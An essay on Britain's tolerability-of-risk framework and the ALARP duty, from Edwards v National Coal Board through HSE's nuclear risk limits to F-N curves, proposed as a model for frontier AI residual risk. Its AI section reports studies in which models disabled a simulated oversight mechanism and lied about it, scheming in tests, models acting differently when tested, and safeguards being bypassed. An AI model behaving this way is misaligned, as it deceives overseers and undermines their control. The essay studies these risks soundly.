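# Tolerability of risk and the ALARP principle as a model for frontier AI

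## Residual risk, tolerable risk and why frontier AI raises the question

British safety regulators use the tolerability of risk framework to decide how much danger an organisation may impose on its workers and neighbours. Its central requirement is that whoever creates a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The classic definition of that phrase comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in a case against the National Coal Board. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, first set out the framework in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), then extended it to workplace hazards in general in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). More recently, researchers have proposed using the methods of reactor and aircraft safety for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose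 AI models at a given time.

Nobody knows how to make a frontier AI model or a nuclear reactor perfectly safe. Nuclear regulators had to explain in public how much risk they would allow to remain and why, and AI developers now face the same question.

### Hazard, risk and what remains

HSE distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which are interchangeable in ordinary speech. A hazard is anything that can cause harm. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, gives the example of water on a staircase. Risk is the likelihood that the hazard will do harm, combined with how bad the harm would be. The same puddle is a small risk on the bottom step in a house with two nimble adults, and a much larger one at the top of the stairs in a care home.

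People often leave out one half of that definition without noticing. In 1988, HSE pointed out that a racegoer who sees a steeplechaser heading for a high fence and calls the jump risky may mean only that a fall would be nasty, not that one is likely. HSE also wanted the event specified, since a probability is meaningless until it is clear what it is a probability of.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once every safeguard is in place. A visitor may still fall on a clean staircase with a handrail and a non-slip mat. Removing the staircase would end that risk, but it would also cut off the upstairs rooms. HSE's staff guide lists among the "fallacies" about ALARP the belief that a company which meets the standard will have no accidents. According to the guide, some harm will still occur, and only stopping the activity brings the risk from it to zero. Even then, the person who stops takes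 on some other risk, such as a fire at home.

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills a given person. For lightning in Britain it is about one in ten million, and people ignore it apart from taking a few simple precautions. An individual risk figure is only useful if it describes the right group. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where an average over the whole population doesn't show how dangerous the sport is for the people who do it.

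Societal risk is the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. A train crash that kills fifty commuters leads to a public inquiry, while the death of one driver on the way to work gets little attention. When HSE wrote, traffic was killing more than 5,000 people a year in Britain, and people kept driving. The same number of deaths in a single event would have been a national catastrophe. The worst accident in Western Europe since the war, when water overtopped a dam in northern Italy in 1963, had killed a little over 2,000. HSE attributed the difference partly to accountability, because people ask who was responsible for preventing a large accident. In 2001 HSE added that such an accident can destroy trust in regulators and government, even if the arrangements were good and the chance of failure had been remote.

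One of the two measures can be low while the other is high. A chemical works might pose a tiny risk to each of its neighbours and still be capable of killing the whole town in a single accident, so a regulator who looked only at individual risk would miss the danger that most worries residents.

An accident does harm beyond the deaths it causes. In 1988 HSE considered a fuller calculation that would put a price on the lives lost, the emergency response, the ruined land and the political shock, multiply each by its probability, and weigh the total against the benefits of the plant. It concluded that nobody had yet agreed on the accounting conventions for this, so it instead estimated the chance that a typical accident would kill a given number of people, and kept the other consequences in mind.

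### Why "tolerable" and not "acceptable"

The vocabulary came out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on the "tolerable" levels of risk from such stations, because he thought the judgement of what was tolerable should rest on public opinion. This attitude was new, as many experts had regarded the size of industrial risks as their own business, and some said openly that most people only wanted to hear that there was no risk.

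HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it, which means taking it more or less as it stands. To tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and to keep reviewing it and reducing it where possible. A family with a gas boiler tolerates its risk in this sense. They want the heat, they pay for the yearly service, and they would replace the boiler if a safer one became available at a sensible price. A risk can therefore stop being tolerable without getting bigger, for instance if the benefit disappears.

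The weaker word, "tolerable", suits risks that one party imposes on another. A rock climber chooses the danger and gets the pleasure, but the people who live below a dam carry most of its risk while its benefits reach people much further away. HSE observed that people expect imposed risks to be very low compared with the ones they choose, and that they want to know how the imposed ones are controlled. In its 2001 document, HSE also conceded that the willingness to live with a risk is that of "society as a whole", and that some of the people exposed may never agree to it.

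One objection to that concession is obvious: the unwilling neighbour has not tolerated anything. HSE answered that society should settle these questions through public discussion, representative institutions and the law, as it settles other large redistributions of benefits and burdens. The neighbour may still lose, but only after having a voice in the process. This answer is weaker where the people at risk live in other countries and have no vote.

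HSE sorts risks into three bands. Nobody may run an intolerable risk except in extraordinary circumstances, while a broadly acceptable risk is low enough to need no detailed justification. The tolerable band is between these two, and an activity in it may go ahead only if the duty holder, the person or company legally responsible for the risk, has reduced that risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

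### Frontier AI and its severe failures

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, approach AI from the perspective of safety engineering. They use a common definition of frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced models. A model that meets this definition one year may therefore not meet it the next.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of what could go wrong, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. Some of the severe failures it describes begin with a person who wants to do harm. A model might help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, and in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule this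 out. A model might also help with cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

AI systems can also fail without a malicious user. Researchers call a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers or users. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done when questioned. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require systems that are able to undermine human control, have a propensity to use that ability, and are deployed with the access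 to do so.

Experts disagree sharply about whether loss of control will ever happen. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems available at the time could not yet cause loss of control, but their evidence predates December 2025, which makes it old for this field.

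Even the list of hazards for frontier AI is unsettled, a problem reactor engineers rarely face. Feakins and colleagues ask when a model whose training gave it a subtly wrong goal counts as a hazardous event. It might be when the damage could run to billions of dollars, when someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when the model is also superintelligent and scheming. They also ask who should decide.

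### Why partial safeguards leave a residue

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as intended. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe an older view in which researchers look for a single, extremely dependable technique. Anyone who expects to find one can treat residual risk as a minor issue. Dung and Mai find that the more prominent view is now defence in depth, in which developers combine several imperfect protections so that the system can stay safe even if some fail. People who hold this view plan for some residual risk. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, both describe their approach as defence in depth.

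In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. The technique depends on the judges recognising good work, so it can fail when the model makes a claim that no judge can check. The judges should reward the claim only if it is true, but they cannot tell whether it is. Training may also produce a model that behaves well on cases like those in its training and differently elsewhere.

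Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven "failure modes", conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. Every technique was subject to at least one. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiment, so the individual entries in their table are too tentative to rely on alone. It is harder to dispute their more general point that no technique can be arbitrarily reliable, because fallible people write the safety code and fallible physical machines run it. How much safer a combination of techniques is than any one of them depends on whether they fail together.

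The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Feakins and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, which used a training method to cut the rate of scheming (the covert pursuit of unintended goals) from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remaining scheming may count as residual risk that the developer accepts. But the 1% figure is a rate of misbehaviour in tests, which is not enough to judge whether the risk is low enough. Converting it into a yearly chance of serious harm would require knowing how often people run the model, what access it has, and what a scheming model could do with that access.

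Even the optimists expect some risk to remain. Jan Leike, who works at the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that fairly simple additions to training there reduced one worrying kind of misbehaviour to "essentially 0" in models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He expects safeguards to improve step by step along with the models. But he calls the best available measure of alignment very imperfect, and notes that current methods rely on people being able to read and understand what a model produces, which may not last. The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He adds that the risk would probably be lower if the world were trying very hard.

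*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a short essay on the trends of early 2026, argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Since risk combines probability with severity, the residual risk can grow even as better alignment makes failures rarer.

Someone therefore has to decide how much residual risk is tolerable. The operator of a British reactor argues that the plant is safe, and an inspector who is not satisfied can refuse the licence. For frontier AI, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. They also found that developers' published safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power. A few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of these frameworks into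 law.

Borrowing the reactor regulator's method would run into two difficulties. The first is that the harm may have no practical upper limit. Feakins and colleagues remark that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, its severity "would appear to be infinite". If risk is probability multiplied by severity, $R = p \times S$, then an infinite $S$ makes $R$ infinite whether $p$ is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. A safeguard that made catastrophe a million times less likely would not change $R$, so $R$ could not be used to distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. Feakins and colleagues think that ALARP eases the problem, because the test is whether a further reduction is worth its cost, not whether the total risk is small. But the value of that further reduction also depends on $S$.

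The probability is also hard to estimate. For a reactor, analysts collect the failure rates of components and people, work out what each important failure would release, and model how the weather would carry it to a person at a given location. There is no comparable record of failures for loss of control over an AI system. Tests are a poor substitute because performance before deployment does not reliably predict risk in use, and leading models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

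## The legal duty and the three bands of risk, 1949 to 1992

### A rock fall at Marine Colliery

Joseph Edwards was a timberman at Marine Colliery, who set the props that hold up a coal mine's tunnels. He was walking along a "travelling road", a passage miners use to reach their work, when a large amount of material fell from its side and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. It contained a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the material around it. A fossilised tree had formed this one, and there was no visible sign of the defect.

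The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the ruling by the legal advice organisation CASCAIDr, explains that this duty was absolute. An owner who breached it could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. The National Coal Board argued that the walls had been strong and firm, and that if it had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, which would cost far too much.

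The Court of Appeal rejected the idea that the Board had to choose between supporting all the roads and supporting none. The Board only had to support the roads that needed it, and it had never tried to find out whether this was one of them. More than half of the existing roads already had artificial support, yet its officials had not considered whether they could reasonably support this one. The Board had to show that props on this road would not have been worth the cost, and it had no comparison of cost and risk to put before the court. It therefore lost, although nobody had shown that the props would have been worth the cost.

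In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible", so an owner need not do everything that engineers could do. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner is excused from acting only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. A measure is therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk.

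Asquith added that the owner must do this computation before the accident. A company is in a weak position if it first works out the cost of a remedy after somebody has died. The timing also gives a careful owner some protection, because the risk that counts is the one that existed before the accident.

The phrase was already in the 1911 Act, and the House of Lords had considered it in *Coltness Iron v Sharp*, a Scottish mining case, about a decade before 1949. In a 1946 negligence case, Asquith had defended taking the drawbacks of precautions into account. He observed that if every train in the country kept to five miles an hour, there would be fewer accidents, but national life would become intolerably slow.

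*McCarthy v Coldair*, a 1951 Court of Appeal case that relied on *Edwards*, shows how the duty to take a precaution depends on the size of the risk. An electrician was climbing a ten-foot ladder in a factory when it slipped. Lord Justice Denning thought that posting a man at the foot of every ladder, however short, would burden industry out of proportion to the danger. But this ladder stood on a semi-glazed floor where it could easily slide, so the risk was substantial and the factory should have taken steps to prevent the fall.

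### From mines to every workplace

For the next quarter of a century the duty came from statutes about particular kinds of workplace, such as the Coal Mines Act and the Factories Act 1937. The Robens Committee reviewed safety, health and welfare at work in 1972. According to William Holmes, an HSE official writing in a personal capacity, the committee did not believe that ever more rules, enforced by ever more inspectors, could make workplaces safe. It gave the main responsibility to the people who create risks and those who work with them. It wanted the law to state general duties, with regulations adding more specific goals where necessary (*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*).

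Parliament followed this advice in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act requires whoever controls a work activity, usually an employer, to protect both workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty applies even to machines and chemicals that the Act does not mention, so it covers technologies invented after 1974. According to Holmes, the duty is qualified in this way because an unqualified one might be impossible to fulfil and because precautions should be in keeping with the risk.

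*Edwards* concerned civil liability, but Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that the general duties of the 1974 Act are part of the criminal law. They credit the Act with much of the fall in deaths at work, from more than 650 a year when it became law to fewer than 200 when they wrote. They acknowledge that other social and economic trends may have helped, and the totals alone don't show how much of the fall was due to the Act.

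Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes an exception to the usual rule that the prosecution in a criminal trial must prove every part of its case. Where the offence is a failure to do something so far as is reasonably practicable, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable "to do more than was in fact done". According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability*, when an employer is prosecuted under the Act's main duties, the prosecution need only prove that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury, and the employer must then prove the defence. The prosecution does not have to identify the precaution that the employer should have taken.

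Within months, an MP, Mr Skeet, asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, began his reply with "No" (Hansard, 18 February 1975). He reasoned that defendants would already have considered what means were practicable, since the statute required them to. An employer who has done the weighing can present it in court, but one who hasn't is in the same position as the Coal Board.

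The rule is still uncomfortable, because a court can convict a defendant who was careful but cannot prove it. Lower courts disagreed about the rule for a time. The law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof* reports that the Court of Appeal appears to have settled the matter in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* in December 2002. LRB Consulting's *Section 40 is not your friend* confirms that section 40 survived the challenge.

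### Why reactors needed a limit as well as a duty

Asquith's scales compare a risk with the cost of reducing it, but they do not show whether the remaining risk is too high for anyone to bear. Suppose a factory exposed each of its neighbours to a 1 in 50 chance of death every year, and the next improvement would cost many billions of pounds and barely reduce that risk. The owner might be able to prove gross disproportion and keep operating, though most people would say the factory should close.

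One judge, Lord Reid, had proposed a rule that would close it in *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 negligence case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground. He said that people must not create a substantial risk to others, however difficult the precautions might be, and that if a club could not play cricket on a ground without creating such a risk, it should not play there at all. None of the other judges endorsed this, and the courts continued to move towards weighing cost against risk. The rule also needed a way to tell when a risk was substantial, and Lord Reid gave no number for that threshold.

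Safety regulators already set numerical limits on exposure to some hazardous substances. For radioactive materials, asbestos and lead, HSE describes a regime with two parts. The regulator sets a level of exposure that is only just tolerable and that nobody may exceed, and each employer must then reduce exposure as far below that level as is reasonably practicable. Radiation shows why both parts are needed. Radiological protection is based on the assumption that any dose can do harm, and that at low doses the chance of cancer rises in proportion to the dose. If so, no limit above zero is completely safe, and a worker exposed to just less than the limit is still at risk. But without a limit, a worker's protection would depend on how expensive the shielding was.

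One of the 13 recommendations in Layfield's report on the Sizewell B inquiry was to be equally explicit about the whole risk from a nuclear power station, including accidents. On 7 December 1987 a minister told the Commons that HSE planned to publish a discussion document in the new year (Hansard), and *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* followed in February 1988. Holmes sees the document as a deliberate move away from the idea that things are either safe or not safe.

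HSE's tables of comparisons used estimates for medicine and sport from a 1983 report by a Royal Society study group on risk assessment. The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards also quoted the study group, and HSE adopted the committee's thinking in its advice on building homes near chemical plants.

One of the study group's figures is the basis for the top line of HSE's scale of familiar dangers. It put the risk of rock climbing at 1 death in 25,000 hours. Someone who climbs for five hours every weekend spends 260 hours a year on the rock, and

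$$260 \times \frac{1}{25{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{100}.$$

The hourly figure dated from 1961, and by 1992 HSE thought it still held only for people who climb alone. This is typical of the material the framework grew from, which showed roughly how large a risk was but was often old and sometimes based on few deaths.

HSE invited comments on the 1988 document and published all of them that November. Michael Barnes QC also examined the document at the public inquiry into Hinkley Point C, a proposed nuclear power station in Somerset, and his conclusions shaped the 1992 revision.

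### Where the numbers came from

For individual risk, the 1992 document put these figures on the edges of the three bands, and added a stricter benchmark for new reactors:

| Yearly risk of death | What the figure marks | What HSE compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit of the tolerable band for workers | The most dangerous jobs that large groups of workers do |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a member of the public, from any large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
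| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station | What a new station could achieve |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of the broadly acceptable band | Electrocution at home |

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks that large groups of workers ordinarily accept. Incomplete statistics suggested that coal miners at the face, roofers and offshore oil workers ran a risk of around 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and fairly small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, ran a higher risk. HSE thought 1 in 1,000 a year was a reasonable limit for any substantial group over a large part of a working life.

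This infers what the law should allow from what people already do, which is open to question. A man may work in a mine because his town has no other jobs, and in that case his working there is poor evidence that the risk is tolerable. Setting the limit at the highest risk found in existing practice also ensured that hardly any existing industry would exceed it, so most of the pressure to improve would have to come from the duty to reduce risk below the limit.

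The limit for the public is ten times stricter. HSE explained that workers know about the risk and have some choice about running it, whereas a plant's neighbours cannot choose and some are especially susceptible to radiation. These are good reasons for a lower limit, but they don't explain why the factor is ten rather than five or fifty. HSE wrote that the limit should be at least ten times lower, then noted that the result "as it happens" equals the average risk of dying on the roads. The comparison helps readers picture the limit, but HSE didn't derive the limit from it.

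The benchmark for new reactors came from Barnes, who had proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit of acceptable risk to the public. HSE read this as his condition for accepting Hinkley Point C, not as a limit for every plant in the country. It therefore kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for all industries and adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, because designers could broadly achieve it. The benchmark can become stricter as engineering improves. Old reactors do not automatically have to meet it, but their owners must make whatever improvements are practicable and justify at periodic reviews why the reactors should stay open. Eventually a reactor closes, either because the improvements cost more than its owner will pay or because the regulator insists.

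Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE rejected it as a test of tolerability because the average depends on which workers are counted. An operator could lower it by including office staff who never go near the reactor, without making anyone safer. HSE thought the limit was more useful as a check for managers.

The bottom of the scale is 1 in 1,000,000, the chance of picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar. It is about the yearly risk of being electrocuted at home, and a hundredth of the risk of dying in traffic. HSE argued, without calling the risk negligible, that a risk of this size does not worry people or change how they behave if it brings some benefit and proper precautions are in place.

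Each figure is easier to judge beside the risk of dying from any cause. A 20-year-old man in Britain had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year. An extra risk of 1 in 1,000,000 would raise that chance by about 0.1%. The public limit of 1 in 10,000 would raise it by 11%, and the workers' limit would slightly more than double it.

HSE used different figures for new housing near a chemical works. These were based on the chance of a "dangerous dose", one that would kill susceptible people and badly distress or injure most others. HSE advised against substantial housing where that chance was above 1 in 100,000 a year, and wanted it below 1 in 3,000,000 for some developments with many vulnerable people. These thresholds are lower than the reactor limits, but they count a harm that most people would survive. They also apply to housing that nobody has built yet, which is cheap to prevent.

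### How the limit and the duty work together

Radiation doses show how the two parts fit. The unit is the millisievert, and people in Britain received about two a year from natural sources. On the estimates that HSE used in 1992, each millisievert carries a 5 in 100,000 risk of fatal cancer. A yearly dose of $d$ millisieverts therefore gives an average yearly risk of

$$R = \frac{5d}{100{,}000} = \frac{d}{20{,}000}.$$

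A dose of 20 millisieverts a year corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000, the limit for workers. The regulations still allowed 50 millisieverts, a risk of 1 in 400 for a worker who received that dose every year. This dose limit was based on an older, lower estimate of the danger. While new regulations were pending, the Health and Safety Commission, HSE's parent body, issued guidance that in effect lowered it to 20.

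Suppose a maintenance worker receives 10 millisieverts a year from repairing coolant pipes, a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is half the limit. If a movable screen costing a few thousand pounds would halve the dose, the law requires the operator to buy it, even though the dose is already below the maximum. An operator prosecuted for not buying it would have to prove under section 40 that the screen was not reasonably practicable, which would be hard at that price.

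If the same worker were receiving 60 millisieverts, the operator would have to bring the dose below the limit whatever the cost. For the most serious risks, HSE said, an employer must meet the basic standard even if doing so puts it out of business. Once the dose is below the limit, the operator can take cost into account again. If the only remaining improvement were a robot that cost many millions and reduced the dose by a fraction of a millisievert, the operator could prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit and stop there.

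In practice, the duty did more than the limit to keep doses low. Nuclear workers received about 1 millisievert a year on average, a twentieth of the new limit, although a few received more than 5. The averages do not show how much of this was due to the law and how much to engineering that operators wanted anyway.

The duty also becomes more demanding as the risk rises. HSE expected an employer close to the limit to spend a great deal even on a marginal reduction, and one near the bottom of the tolerable band to spend little or nothing. It described gross disproportion as a multiplier on the value of the safety gained. If $C$ is the cost of a measure, $B$ the value of the harm it prevents and $k$ the multiplier, an employer may refuse the measure only when

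$$C > kB, \qquad k > 1,$$

and $k$ increases with the level of risk. The courts had never given $k$ a value, and neither HSE nor industry had asked them to, since both disliked the idea of regulating by arbitrary numbers. HSE thought that a precise value would rarely matter, because the cost of further safety usually jumps at some point and makes the answer obvious. Where cost rises smoothly there is no such point, and HSE admitted that the rule then does not show where to stop. The extent of the safety demanded of reactors is still in dispute: the government has accepted all 47 recommendations of a review of nuclear regulation led by John Fingleton, as British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* reports.

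Holmes helps explain why the framework has this shape. Regulators can start from equity, which gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, from utility, which compares the cost of each measure with its benefit, or from technology, which means requiring the best available equipment. Each approach has problems when used alone. For instance, a regulator who considered only utility could sacrifice a few people whose protection is expensive, and one who considered only technology would force a furniture workshop to be as clean as a pharmaceutical factory. The framework takes its upper limit from equity and the weighing below it from utility, while advances in technology gradually expand what counts as practicable.

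### What the numbers could not do

HSE took a method developed for radiation dose, which an inspector can read from a worker's dosemeter, and applied it to the probability that a reactor will release radioactivity in the next year, which analysts have to calculate because they can't measure it directly. HSE openly acknowledged this difference.

HSE illustrated the calculation with a reactor's main feedwater pumps, which supply its boilers. Suppose that experience elsewhere suggests the pumps will fail once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down automatically, and the shutdown system fails about once in 100,000 demands. The chance that both fail is

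$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

per year, which HSE judged remote enough to need no further precaution, provided that nothing which stops the pumps can also affect the shutdown system. Without that condition the multiplication is wrong. If one event can disable both, the true figure may be far higher than either component's record suggests. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause defeats several safeguards at once. An assessor who finds that a power cut would stop both emergency pumps may therefore require one to run on electricity and the other on steam.

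Analysts plot many thousands of such sequences for every design. The exercise forces them to search for weaknesses systematically, and HSE valued this at least as much as the resulting total. The total is rough because some failure rates come from engineers' judgement where there are no data, and because nobody can be certain that the analysts have thought of everything, including sabotage. HSE warned against taking a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 literally. The figure meant that the risk was about a hundred times lower than one people can judge from experience, such as dying in a car crash.

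The 1988 document first put the chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in 1,000,000 a year. After allowing for what the analysts could not quantify, it said only that the chance was between that and 1 in 100,000. The figures in the framework are themselves only a factor of ten apart, so an uncertainty of this size can move a risk from one side of a boundary to the other. The numbers can show that a plant is far inside the tolerable band, but they are a poor basis for deciding a close case.

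Human error was the largest gap. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments and suspended the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, the staff removed one safety device after another so they could run an experiment. A single such misunderstanding can undo several layers of protection, and these errors are too rare to provide reliable statistics. HSE argued that their rarity at least puts an upper bound on the risk, and that good design could keep human and similar factors from raising the chance of a large release by as much as ten times. The tenfold figure was a judgement, and the argument from rarity depends on a long operating record, since a new kind of plant also has few recorded errors simply because it has hardly run.

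The figures also include only deaths, which are all weighted equally. HSE estimated that a typical fatal accident shortens the victim's life by 35 years, and a radiation-induced cancer by about 15, so comparing the two one for one makes radiation look worse than it is. But many people dread radiation more than traffic, partly because they cannot feel it and it may harm unborn children. HSE considered this a legitimate concern, and said that the same 1 in 1,000 risk from two hazards need not mean the same to everyone. The limits for individuals also do not settle how often society should allow an accident that kills hundreds, so HSE needed a separate measure for that.

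### Benefits and consent

HSE claimed authority to weigh the benefits of individual safety measures, but not the benefits of nuclear power itself. When it asked whether a second emergency pump was worth its price, it compared the extra safety with the extra cost, without asking whether the country needed the power station. HSE concluded in its 1992 document that Parliament and the public had to make that decision, weighing the benefits of nuclear power against the risks HSE had described. The country could reasonably decide not to build a reactor even if it met every numerical criterion in the document.

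The public also had some say in the standards, because the Health and Safety Commission had members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public. The law barred the Commission from instructing HSE on individual licences, a rule meant to keep industry and politics out of judgements about particular plants.

HSE wrote that the final judgement about a risk belonged to the people who have to bear it. Its limits only partly reflect this, because HSE based them mainly on accident statistics and its own judgement, then invited comments. Road deaths show what risks people tolerate in order to travel, but little about what they would accept from a reactor they never asked for. National limits also do not ensure that the people who bear the risk get the benefit. HSE noted that the French electricity company EDF addressed this more directly by giving communities near its nuclear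 stations cheaper power and subsidised local amenities.

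## F-N curves and the limit for accidents that kill many people

HSE's 1992 document gives the example of a supermarket near a chemical works, on a plot where someone living in a house would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. A shopper might spend an hour a week in the store, so the risk to any one shopper is very small, but a major accident would be a disaster because the store is full of people. When HSE advised planners, it therefore treated groups of people as equivalent to a number of houses. It counted 100 people in a shop or pub, or 25 people in a hotel, as ten houses.

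Each person's limit for individual risk is the same however many others are exposed, though some engineers try to adjust it for the number of people. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes the common mistake of reasoning that if 1 in 100,000 a year is tolerable for one person, then the limit for ten must be 1 in 1,000,000.

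### Farmer's line for reactors

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety specialist, proposed an early limit on large accidents at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in 1967. Griesmeyer and Okrent report in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* that Farmer measured the size of a reactor accident by how much iodine-131 escaped, because it is one of the most important volatile fission products. He then drew a line on a graph of frequency against size, with both axes logarithmic, and any accident above the line was too frequent for its size.

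The line had a slope of −1.5, so an accident with ten times the release had to be about 32 times rarer ($10^{1.5} \approx 32$). A large accident on the line would add less to the expected harm than a small one. Farmer also wanted each reactor to cause fewer than 0.01 premature deaths a year. Later British papers changed the slope to −1, which removed the extra strictness for large accidents.

Farmer's line was the same for a reactor beside a city as for one on an empty coast, so anyone estimating how many people might die had to analyse each site separately.

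Other British specialists doubted that a special limit for large accidents was useful. At the same symposium, Adams and Stone of the Central Electricity Generating Board proposed limiting only individual risk. They argued that the possible death toll was far too uncertain, because it depended much more on the size and conditions of a release than on the choice of site. In 1975, Bowen thought it would be hard to show that a plant met a very low limit. After a catastrophe, people could not easily tell whether they had been unlucky or had accepted an analysis that greatly underestimated the risk. He preferred to keep the ordinary limit and demand much more confidence, around 99%, that the plant met it. Bowen had found a real weakness, because a line on a graph of frequency against size does not account for uncertainty in the frequency.

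### Drawing an F-N curve

For each number of deaths $N$, an F-N curve gives the yearly frequency $F(N)$ of accidents at a particular plant that kill $N$ or more people. Farmer's line is a limit, but Lindell warned in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* that people sometimes mistake boundaries like it for graphs of how probable accidents of each size are.

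Take an invented chemical works that can have only four kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Times in 100,000 years | Times in 100,000 years that an accident kills at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in the loading bay | 2 | 400 | 452 |
| Tank explosion | 10 | 40 | 52 |
| Gas cloud over the works | 60 | 10 | 12 |
| Gas cloud over the town | 300 | 2 | 2 |

The last column comes from a running total that starts with the worst accident and works up the table: 2, then 2 + 10 = 12, then 12 + 40 = 52, then 52 + 400 = 452. Dividing each total by 100,000 gives $F(N)$. The curve is a staircase that starts at 0.00452 a year, drops after 2, 10 and 60 deaths, and ends at 300. Both axes are logarithmic because the rare accidents would be too close to zero to see on linear axes.

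The curve also contains the expected number of deaths a year. An accident that kills 60 people counts once in $F(1)$, once in $F(2)$ and so on up to $F(60)$, so adding up all the values counts each death once:

$$E = \sum_{N \ge 1} F(N) = 0.024.$$

Multiplying each accident's frequency by its deaths and adding the results gives the same total. A third of that total comes from the loading-bay fire, which people outside the works would not consider a disaster.

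### Canvey Island and the 50-death criterion

A regulator needs a limit to judge whether a curve is too high. Britain's limit comes from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where oil and chemical plants operated beside a town. In 1976, after a public inquiry into whether to revoke planning permission for another refinery, ministers asked for a study of the dangers. The first report came out on 20 June 1978 (Hansard, 1978). GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* calls the Canvey work the most comprehensive hazard assessment of non-nuclear installations in the United Kingdom. By August one oil company, Occidental, had deferred its refinery indefinitely, but the local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, told the Commons that the threat was "merely suspended" (Hansard, 1978).

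A second report followed in 1981. After improvements to the plants, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances later used that judgement to set a numerical limit for its study of the transport of dangerous goods. According to HSE's 1992 document, the upper limit for a local community was a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 500 people. The limit is therefore based on what ministers accepted in one town, where the plants already existed and closing them would have been expensive.

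In its 2001 document HSE proposed a stricter limit, under which an accident killing 50 or more people in a single event "should be regarded as intolerable" if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE again cited Canvey, but did not explain why it had lowered the threshold from 500 deaths to 50. One possible reason is that the older limit covered a community's risk from a cluster of plants, while the new one covers a "single major industrial activity".

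HSE intended the criterion for cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, such as whether a chemical works should keep operating next to a housing estate. It warned that the criterion might not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

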